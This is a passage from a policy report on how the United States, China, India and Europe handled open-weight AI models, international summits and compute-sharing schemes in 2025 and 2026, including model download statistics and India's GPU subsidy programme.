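The American plan supported open models because they offer independence from closed providers, control over sensitive data, and access to the weights for research. It leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", and its section on open models does not discuss misuse. The plan also assigned NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had advised monitoring the risks of open weights.

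Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. The tests could include open models, but the plan gives no guidance on what should happen if one fails.

Anyone who needs a lot of computing power often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud company, which few universities can afford. To address this, America's AI Action Plan proposes spot and forward markets like those for commodities, so that a laboratory could buy a few weeks of computing at the current price or fix a price for later. This would shorten the commitment without necessarily making the chips cheaper. The plan also supports the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers access to companies' computing, models and data.

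China's plan is more international than the American one but less specific. It does not mention model weights. The resources it proposes sharing include "technical documentation and API documentation", which companies with closed models also publish. It supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology without defining the term, so a government could withhold whatever it considers sensitive. But it calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities, which the American section on open models lacks.

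The Chinese plan encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. It does not specify what China, itself a leading country in AI, would provide. The American plan offers technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", mostly as exports.

The governments also disagreed about where to negotiate. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and supported the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The White House complained that the UN, the G7 and other bodies had too often promoted burdensome rules, and told its diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence" in those bodies.

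### Why Washington backed open models

The US government openly wanted other countries to build on American models. According to America's AI Action Plan, open models "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". The plan calls for the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

Kratsios made the same case to ministers from Pacific economies on 5 August. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he acknowledged that governments handling sensitive data "cannot always employ a closed proprietary model" and said the best open models might set industry standards. He offered the ministers "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization", all based on American technology.

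A free model can serve this aim because its users write software for it, fine-tune it and train their staff to use it, which makes switching to a competitor more expensive. They also need chips, which American companies can sell them.

In VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, wrote that many people were surprised to see open models among the administration's top priorities. He described them as a key part of its strategy for beating China. The plan also gave practical reasons for supporting open models that would apply without a foreign rival. The administration wanted American technology to win, but it did not prefer open models to closed ones and left companies to decide how to release their technology.

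### Why Beijing backed them

Chinese leaders presented open technology as a benefit to poorer countries. At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang offered to help countries, "especially those in the Global South", and promised that China would be more open in sharing open-source technology, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*. The action plan calls AI as a whole, rather than open models specifically, an "international public good". A later report from Fudan University in Shanghai lists the supply of open-source models among the ways China turns AI from a resource held by a few countries into a tool for development. The report comes from a university centre that China launched at the same conference, so it is better evidence of how China wanted others to see its policy than of what the policy achieved.

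Open models may also help China cope with American limits on its access to advanced chips, but the evidence that this was a motive is much weaker. Chronicle.lu reported that Li warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned a shortage of chips without naming the United States. The action plan calls for fewer "technology barriers". Neither Li nor the plan describes open models as a way around the chip limits.

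The case for this motive therefore rests mostly on how open release works. A Chinese company with too few chips would struggle to serve customers around the world from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware, and outside developers can improve it for free. The company would still face the harder problem of finding enough chips to train its next model.

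The timing also suggests that the Chinese government was partly following its companies. DeepSeek released R1 six months before the plan, and Alibaba had already published several generations of its Qwen models. Both companies had commercial reasons to release weights, such as attracting developers who would not have paid for an unfamiliar Chinese service.

### The American AI Exports Program

On the day the American plan came out, President Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), an order creating a programme to sell American AI abroad. Groups of companies were to propose complete packages, each with five parts: computing hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group also had to name the countries it wanted to sell to and explain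 who would build, own and run the data centres.

The government would help the chosen groups with loans, guarantees, investment, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies. These are existing tools for promoting exports, and the order added no new budget. It did not require a package to include an open-weight model, so a company could offer a closed one. Even with an open model, a buyer would depend on American chips and perhaps an American cloud service, which limits the sovereignty that Kratsios offered.

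The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the order's 90-day deadline, according to the law firm Steptoe. A week later it asked the public how the programme should work. Its request, in the Federal Register (2025), contains 28 questions, none of them about open weights. They include whether foreign companies should be allowed to join and whether to create a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies. The department received 238 comments.

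At the end of 2025 the programme therefore had rules in preparation but no packages. The administration announced additions to the programme in New Delhi in February 2026, and the department invited proposals on 1 April, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026).

### China's two proposals in Shanghai

Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the conference. TechNode (2025) reported that it would tentatively have its headquarters in Shanghai and would aim to strengthen global governance, respond to the needs of the Global South and narrow the digital divide. DW reported that it would also promote open-source development. The proposal was only an invitation at this stage. A year later, 29 countries agreed to found the organisation, now known as WAICO, as Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at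 WAIC* reported.

The conference also launched the International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes it as a way to use the "collective wisdom" of open-source developers, encourage joint development and reduce digital divides while respecting intellectual property. The summary does not mention a fund, a secretariat or any duty to release models.

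The American programme had more practical tools, but it was designed to generate sales. Under its own initiative, China asked less of its partners and promised them less. In practice, China's offer in 2025 was a growing supply of models that anyone could already download.

### How many people used Chinese models

Three studies measured the use of open models during 2025, and their results look very different because they counted different things.

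*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading language models from Hugging Face since November 2023. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the same site but included models for images, speech and other tasks. It counted at most one download per user per day and left out models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

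*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measured use instead of downloads by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Chinese open models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Language-model downloads | November 2023 to March 2025 | 29% | United States 52% |
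| Lambert and Brand | Language-model downloads | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | United States 35% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all kinds of model under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | United States 15.8% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens from open and closed models on OpenRouter | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% | Other open models 13.7%, closed models from outside China about 70% |
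| Lambert and Brand | Tokens from the leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | All others 27.3% |

The 13 per cent and 72.7 per cent figures both come from OpenRouter. The 13 per cent is an average over a year and includes closed models, which most customers still used. The 72.7 per cent covers a single month and only the open models in OpenRouter's top ten. Chinese models had therefore taken over much of the open market, but not the whole market. Their share of all tokens rose quickly, from as little as 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025.

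Another explanation for the small Chinese lead that Longpre and colleagues found is that their table credits adapted models to whoever adapted them. If a volunteer compresses a Chinese model to run on a laptop, the table counts downloads of that version under the volunteer. More than half of the downloads in the table went to models from individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt or repackage other developers' work.

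According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, at about the time the two governments published their plans. The exact date is uncertain because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to 10 July. By March 2026 the Chinese lead was 428 million downloads, and other measures, such as the number of fine-tuned versions, also favoured China.

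Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total of 1.15 billion downloads, mainly because of small models. These are cheap to run, and automated tests download them repeatedly, so a million downloads may represent far fewer users. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers counts only once. OpenRouter avoids both problems, but Longpre and colleagues decided not to use it because they thought its customers and models were too unrepresentative.

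### The American releases

Meta had been the leading American publisher of open weights, but developers lost interest after it released Llama 4 in April 2025. By August no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. The release came too soon after the action plan to have resulted from it, but it gave the administration the kind of American alternative it wanted. From July 2025 to March 2026, people downloaded OpenAI's open models 79 million times and DeepSeek's 118 million times. Six months after release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age.

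Other American developers also gained users. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, NVIDIA's open models had 30.7 million downloads, those of the non-profit Ai2 had 14.8 million, and IBM's had 8.6 million. Lambert and Brand compare these figures with Qwen's 942 million, but the Qwen total goes back to 2023. Even so, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone, more than the other three combined over the whole period. Lambert and Brand also run a project that campaigns for more American open models, which gives them a reason to emphasise the gap.

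The White House had hoped that American open models would become a standard in academic research. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles to find which models researchers used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 22 per cent used Qwen, 8.6 per cent used Llama and 0.7 per cent used gpt-oss. OpenAI's GPT family, which is mostly closed, was the most common at 44 per cent.

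Much of Qwen's success came from inside China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37 per cent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, about 18 per cent used open-weight models from other countries, about twice the share that used Chinese ones.

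## New Delhi, February 2026, where the United States, China and Europe signed the same text

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It opened most of the event to the public, and more than 150,000 people registered, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026). Dozens of sessions dealt with open-source AI and related subjects. The governments' declaration came out on 21 February, a day later than expected, and was the first since Bletchley that the United States, China and the European Union all endorsed.

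### The sentence on open source

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has one sentence on openness. In it, under the heading "Economic Growth and Social Good", the governments state that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help make AI systems easier to scale up, reproduce and adapt.

An application is the product people use, such as a tutoring app or an advice service for farmers, and the model is only one part of it. An app that sends every question to a closed model is still open-source if its developer publishes all of the app's code. The sentence therefore doesn't cover weights or training data. "Other accessible AI approaches" is even broader, since a free chatbot running on a closed model is accessible to anyone with a phone.

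In the declaration, the signatories say that open-source applications can be useful, but they do not promise to publish anything or ask companies to do so. Some press reports wrongly described it as a call for developers to make their models public.

In Paris, governments had said that their work focused on "open AI models" that comply with national frameworks. The New Delhi wording is weaker because it doesn't mention models and because "where appropriate" lets a government hold back for any reason, not only when its own rules require it. But the New Delhi signatories explain what open source is good for, which the Paris signatories did not. Mittal, who studied the summit for the think tank Carnegie India, takes the sentence to mean that openness is useful in some contexts but not unconditionally good. That is a fair reading of "where appropriate", though Mittal applies it to open-source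 AI in general.

The qualifiers were in the text by 10 February, when officials circulated a revised draft to EU governments. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces that draft, and the sentence on open source matches the final text word for word, including "where appropriate". Over the next 11 days officials corrected some grammar and spelling and filled in the list of endorsers, which the draft gives as "A, B and C". Because the draft revised an earlier text, it does not show which government asked for the qualifiers.

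India had also prepared initiatives under seven themes, including a charter on access to AI resources and two online collections of tools and examples. For five of the themes, governments only "take note" of the result, a phrase that was also in the February draft. They use the slightly more approving "recognize" for a collection of security tools and a set of principles on efficient AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text, which is about two pages long.

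### Who endorsed it

Published totals differ because governments kept joining after the summit, and because some reports count only countries.

| Announced | Total | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 88 | First list, with 86 countries and two international organisations |
| 22 February | 89 | Bangladesh joined |
| 24 February | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined |
| Later list from the ministry | 92 | Colombia joined |

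Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down the first total. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that Bangladesh had become the 89th endorser. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, still shows the list as it stood then. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) covers the next two endorsers.

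All 27 EU member states are on the ministry's list. So are Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had not signed in Paris. South Africa and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are not on the list. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that it required very little of them.

### What the United States offered

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Like Vice President Vance in Paris, he argued that a focus on safety protects the companies that already lead the market, and he added that it shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

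He proposed "real AI sovereignty" instead, which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country, so he said governments should adopt the best available components now, preferably American ones, while their own companies develop. He said "They build it; it's yours" about the data centres that American firms could build abroad.

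Open models had a small part in this plan. Kratsios said in one sentence that American companies and open-source models would let countries train and fine-tune AI for their own languages and cultures "without embedded political orthodoxies". He did not name China, but the phrase recalls criticism of DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen. He did not promise that any American company would release a model.

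Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, proposed a stricter test of sovereignty in his speech. According to Fortune, he argued that every government and hospital that depends on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". A country that owns an American-built data centre but rents a closed model does not have that button, because the developer can end the service. It would have more control with an American open-weight model, although it would still need replacement chips. Mensch sells an alternative to the American companies, but the distinction is valid regardless of his commercial interest. Kratsios did not distinguish between renting a closed model and running an open-weight one.

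The delegation also expanded the American AI Exports Program, the scheme for selling complete packages of American AI abroad. Under a National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department would include a partner country's leading AI companies in the packages. The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank, while the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would offer new financing. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help countries use AI in public services. NIST would help develop common security standards for AI agents.

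These programmes address what Kratsios thought were the two obstacles holding back developing countries, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill. Neither his speech nor the White House summary gives a budget for any of them, or requires a package to include an open-weight model. The financing is meant to help countries buy American technology, so much of the money would return to American suppliers.

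### Why Washington signed this time

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the American endorsement that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The inference is plausible but incomplete, because the Paris statement, which the United States declined to sign, was not binding either.

The Paris and New Delhi texts differ more in content than in legal force. In Paris, the Americans had reportedly objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the text's title, and to the emphasis on multilateral institutions. The New Delhi declaration uses neither word, nor does it mention "governance", "safety" or the United Nations. Its paragraph on energy calls for efficient systems, which a government can want simply because they are cheaper to run. The signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty",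 recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and praise the wide-scale adoption of AI, which is also the aim of the American export programme. Kratsios could therefore endorse this text and reject global governance without contradicting himself.

Relations between the United States and India may have helped too. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and the materials for making them. Fortune took this as a sign that relations were improving after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. It would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to sign the host's declaration in the same week.

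Britain's change of position is harder to explain by the text. Its ministers had complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The New Delhi declaration leaves out global governance, and on security it says little more than that governments should understand the subject better. It was hardly an improvement by Britain's stated criteria. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, refusing to sign in Paris and signing in New Delhi, which fits the suspicion that it was following the United States but does not prove it.

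### What the other governments wanted

Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open source and a shared pool of resources to help young people build better AI. This was consistent with earlier Indian policy. Mittal describes three decades in which the government preferred open-source software for public projects, mainly to cut costs and avoid dependence on suppliers. In a survey by India's competition authority, 76 per cent of startups said they built their AI products on open-source technology.

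India treated DeepSeek's model separately from the service that runs it. The government restricted access to DeepSeek hosted on servers in China because it was concerned about where users' data would go. According to Mittal, Indian policymakers privately valued the published model as evidence that a country with limited resources could build its own AI, and as a technical guide to distillation.

China signed the text although it was nearly absent from the summit. Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year and that India is a strategic rival of China. China had promoted open models in Paris and Shanghai, but its signature in New Delhi does not show whether it wanted stronger wording.

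European leaders spoke mostly about independence. President Macron said AI was not a game for two nations. He presented India's small models, which can run on a phone, and France's larger Mistral models as two good ways for a country to keep its autonomy while cooperating with the United States. In a video shown at a British reception, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted the UK to become the "home of open source AI", according to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit*. The declaration his government signed is much less ambitious.

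Many delegates came from middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with enough resources or influence to shape AI policy. President Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland had made several American allies less willing to rely on American technology. Yoshua Bengio said that countries that no longer trusted their partner should prepare a "Plan B". Yann LeCun, who had defended open research on Meta's behalf before the Bletchley summit, was trying to recruit partners to build a shared global model.

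They left without a joint plan. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought other countries lacked leverage because American companies, and to a lesser extent Chinese ones, build nearly all frontier models and don't need those countries' consent. Brookings agreed with Kratsios that most countries cannot build every part of an AI system themselves, but recommended that they use several suppliers and insist that the products work together. A government following this advice might buy American chips but would avoid relying on an American company for everything else.

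### Three reasons to want openness

Mittal's study draws on ten public discussions at the summit, a small part of a programme with hundreds of events. Speakers in these discussions wanted openness for different reasons:

- **Development:** Poorer countries could adopt AI more widely if they did not have to pay for it from scratch. Some speakers feared that this would distract from shortages of skills, infrastructure and effective government.
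- **Independence:** Middle powers could catch up with the United States and China by building on what others had published, perhaps as an informal coalition.
- **Coordination:** AI systems from different countries will increasingly have to work with one another, so they need common technical standards, shared safety principles and tests that are valid across borders.

Mittal thinks openness attracted broad support because it could serve all three aims. But the aims call for different policies. A cheap closed service might be enough for development, at least until the company raised its price. Independence requires weights that nobody can withdraw and computers to run them on. Companies can follow common standards without publishing a model. The United States could therefore support development and common standards without helping anyone become less dependent on American companies.

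The panels came closest to agreement on testing. Speakers wanted open-source tools for evaluating models, so that countries with little money would not each have to build their own. Some added that a company could use an open tool to find a flaw and still not disclose it. They also wanted tests that look for failures in particular places and languages, since most benchmarks measure general performance.

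Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the bluntest warning about misuse. He expected open-source biology models to become capable enough to help people create new pathogens, and called for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenUK attributed his position to commercial interest, since open models could take customers from OpenAI. OpenAI does have that interest, although it had published open weights of its own six months earlier. A commercial motive also does not make the warning wrong. The declaration mentions neither the danger nor the proposed body.

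### What companies promised

On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies that signed include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They voluntarily promised to improve their testing in neglected languages and cultural settings, and to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems by the next summit. The data is meant to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

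The first promise suits closed models better than open ones, because companies such as Meta and Sarvam cannot track what people do with downloaded copies. The statistics may therefore miss much of the use of open models, including by public offices that chose them to keep their data private.

Testing in more languages is easier with open weights, because outsiders can do it without the developer's permission. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the second promise, which they called the first of its kind. They warned that existing tests are poor and that some languages spoken by millions of people appear in only one of them. Translating an English test is often not enough, because a health test written for Western users, for example, may contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India. They want local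 experts to help design the tests, independent researchers to run them and companies to publish the results.

Neither promise concerns severe risks. In Seoul, companies had agreed to set limits on the danger they would accept from a model, and they added nothing to this in New Delhi. The computer scientist Stuart Russell still thought it "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but none of these discussions had reached the official outcome.

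### What open-source groups found missing

Mozilla and OpenUK welcomed the declaration's mention of open source but wanted more than recognition. Linda Griffin, Mozilla's head of global policy, said market concentration was the main neglected subject. Mozilla wants competition authorities to stop a few companies from controlling the cloud services and other channels that open models need to reach users. Griffin also argued that voluntary promises mean little unless someone measures progress against a benchmark, and the declaration does not provide for that.

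Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, had two complaints that India could have addressed easily. She said speakers used "open source", "open weights" and "digital public good" interchangeably, and told Computer Weekly that a paper defining the terms before the summit would have helped. She also objected to a roundtable for chief executives that had 16 company heads and nobody from civil society or the open-source community. Brock feared that governments would write policy for open source without consulting the people who build it.

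Supporters of the digital commons, resources that a community creates and governs together, went further. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) objected that the declaration contains no concrete commitment to open-source AI or to the commons. Recent trade agreements, by contrast, oblige countries to change their laws for the benefit of digital companies. They also warned of "openwashing", in which governments or companies claim to be open but share little. A small country might pay to build an open dataset in its own language, and large AI companies could then train on it for free and sell the results back.

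They propose public funding for the people who maintain open software and data, possibly from a levy on AI, and licences that require users to give something back. A licence that made AI companies pay would probably not meet the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source, which requires that everyone be free to use the system without asking permission. Groups that want more openness therefore disagree about whether commercial users should have to pay.

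Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Computer Weekly that a government could not credibly claim to want AI sovereignty if it financed a foreign company's closed system and neglected domestic and open-source alternatives. The declaration provides no funding for open AI, and the large sums announced in New Delhi were mostly private. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in India within two years. The Indian groups Reliance and Adani together pledged about that much, but Reliance's $110 billion covers seven years and Adani's $100 billion runs until 2035. At a steady pace, they would spend a little over $50 billion in the first two years.

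### Whether Sarvam's models are open

Sarvam AI was the summit's main example of a company building an open model with public money. The Indian government gave it about $24 million in support and said in 2025 that the resulting models would be open source. Accounts of what happened next conflict because they describe the situation on different dates.

Sarvam presented two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, on 18 February. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, reported that the company "will" release them as open source, which suggests it had not yet done so. OpenUK then found a Sarvam licence that prohibited commercial use without written permission, and accused the company of openwashing. The licence may not have covered the same two models, because OpenUK called the ones it criticised Kaze and Edge. OpenUK also noted that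 Sarvam planned an open-weight release the following week.

Sarvam released the models on 6 March, 16 days after launching them. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reported that anyone could download both from Hugging Face and from AIKosh, the Indian government's repository. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) confirmed the licence and that the weights were available. OpenUK was right that Sarvam had not released open models at the summit, but its criticism no longer applies to the licence. Mittal's statement that Sarvam released the models at the summit under Apache 2.0 conflates the launch with the later release.

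The models are open-weight, though Sarvam calls them open-source. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of code, web pages, mathematics, specialised knowledge and text in several languages. The company offers the weights for download but not the data. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires enough detail about the data for an outsider to build a substantially equivalent system, and this description is too general for that. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open projects that serve development, requires the training data itself.

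The government got two models that Indian companies can use and adapt freely. Both were trained from scratch in India on computing power from the government's AI programme. They are well behind the best open models of their size. The larger one scored 18 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 33 for OpenAI's open model of similar size. Both often gave wrong answers when they should have given no answer.

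Sarvam's main claim is that its models are better in Indian languages. In the company's own test, the larger model won about 90 per cent of comparisons with other models across 22 languages. But Sarvam translated the questions from 110 English originals, the approach that Bhatia and colleagues criticise, and used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the answers. The safety institutes had found that models used as judges were least reliable in languages including Telugu and Hindi, both of which Sarvam's test covers. Because the weights are public, speakers of these languages can check the result with their own questions.

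## Shared data, tools and computing after New Delhi

Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India and other governments prepared several schemes for sharing AI resources between countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed that the signatories commit to open-weight models, culturally representative datasets and responsible licences. It also proposed a first hub hosted on India's public supercomputers, with compute credits for partner countries. The declaration includes neither proposal. Instead, governments took note of four voluntary schemes, and one working group proposed a fifth, Maitri.

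| Scheme | What it offers | Who organised it | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Principles on access to AI resources | Working group led by India, Kenya and Egypt | 25 countries and international bodies endorsed it |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Descriptions of AI projects that have worked | Working group on growth and social good | A repository with its first cases |
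| Trusted AI Commons | Testing tools, benchmarks and guidance | Working group on trusted AI | A published framework |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Contacts, shared methods and research partners | India, Singapore and Canada | Governments endorsed its creation |
| Maitri | Shared access to compute, data and models | Working group led by India, Kenya and Egypt | A proposal |

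### What a country can get from them

The Charter is a statement of principles, so a government that endorses it receives no chips, data or money. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) put the number of endorsers at 25 in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Harvard's Ash Center says the declaration's signatories endorsed the Charter, but most of them only took note of it.

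The Global AI Impact Commons is further along. Each entry follows a standard format covering a project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms. It needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition, and courts in Africa are now testing it. Officials elsewhere can use the entry to judge whether the system would work in their own courts, but they must still obtain and pay for the software.

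Carnegie India helped build the Commons, but Singh and colleagues warn that it could become an unreliable archive without a permanent institution, steady funding and people to check the entries. They also want it to include projects that failed or harmed their users, since a ministry deciding what to buy would learn at least as much from those as from successful ones.

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to bring together tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* still described it as a framework in May 2026. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and deploying systems in developing countries. This is probably the same project renamed, since the declaration also avoids the word "safety".

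MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, describes the science network as a virtual network that connects universities and companies through an online platform. Members are to exchange methods, pool resources and find partners and funders for research. The factsheet does not mention the network having its own fund.

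Maitri is the most ambitious of the five and the least developed. The name means "friendship" in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Saurabh Garg, who chaired the working group, presented it as a platform that countries could adopt in parts and adapt to their own laws. It is meant to help countries share compute, data and open models, partly by making better use of existing machines. According to Digital Watch's transcript, the organisers released a working report on shared computing at the same session and planned to spend the following months on comments.

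South Centre's summary of the summit's outcomes gives no budget for any of these schemes. In a discouraging precedent, the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, announced an "AI Commons" in June 2019, held a round table on "AI and Data Commons" in January 2020 and launched a data pledge that July, but six years later governments were announcing commons again.

### How a developer in India gets data and chips

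India's domestic system offers much more than the international schemes. In December 2025 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper that treats compute, datasets and models as digital public goods, according to Digital Watch's *New plan outlines how India will democratise AI infrastructure*. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Find data.** AIKosh, the government's repository, and Bhashini, its language-technology programme, together offer thousands of datasets and models. They cover Indian languages and fields such as health and farming.
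2. **Apply for chip time.** Startups, researchers and universities can apply to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme.
3. **Receive an allocation.** By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about 39,300 hours per project, enough to run eight chips continuously for almost seven months.
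4. **Use a private company's machines.** The chips belong to approved suppliers such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, which bid for the right to provide them.

The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price. After three rounds of bidding, the average was nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and NVIDIA's H100, a powerful chip for training models, cost about 140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At 93 rupees to the dollar, the rate implied by Indian figures from the summit, those prices are about $1.24 and $1.51. The cost of the programme so far can be estimated from the average:

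- Average project: 39,300 hours × 115 rupees = 4.5 million rupees, or about $49,000.
- All 237 projects: 9.318 million hours × 115 rupees = 1.07 billion rupees, or about $11.5 million.
- Share of the IndiaAI Mission's budget: 1.07 billion ÷ 103.72 billion rupees = 1 per cent.

The allocations are also small compared with the supply. India said at the summit that it was providing more than 38,000 GPUs, which could provide 9.318 million hours of computing in about ten days, though some may not have been running yet. The government lists 20 foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, separately from the 237 projects. These models include Sarvam's and range from small language models to large ones that also handle images or sound. The hours used to train them may be additional to the 9.318 million.

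The applicants behind those 20 models keep the intellectual property, so they decide whether to publish models trained at public expense, unless a contract requires otherwise. Sarvam chose to publish, but other companies may not.

### Unused public chips and waiting companies

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later, the same newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that companies were waiting three to four months for chips. Sheetal Lalwani, a founder of the payments company Juspay, said he would spend more on GPUs if he could get them.

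Both accounts may be right. Some of the companies were waiting for chips to install in their own machines, while the public programme rents out chips in a supplier's data centre to projects that officials approve. A robotics company that needs a chip in its laboratory gains little from an idle one in a Mumbai data centre. Many new startups also receive free credits from commercial cloud companies, so a low public price may not attract them in their first year.

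In response, the government will probably encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world, and it has changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of time on them in advance and distribute it as people apply. This removes a problem for startups. Investors say startups can secure chips more easily with a three-year contract but cannot predict their needs that far ahead. Buying in advance also moves the risk to taxpayers. If the government bought every hour at the current average price, it would pay about 50 billion rupees ($540 million), nearly half the mission's budget, whether or not anyone used the chips.

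Foreign customers, such as a Kenyan startup, could rent Indian chips but would pay commercial rates rather than the lower Indian price, because officials do not want to subsidise them. India mainly offers other countries its experience of running such a system. It shared that experience again in October as one of ten pilot countries in ITU's AI for Good Lab, which Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) describes as a way for developing countries to learn from one another.

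### The UN's fund and China's data organisation

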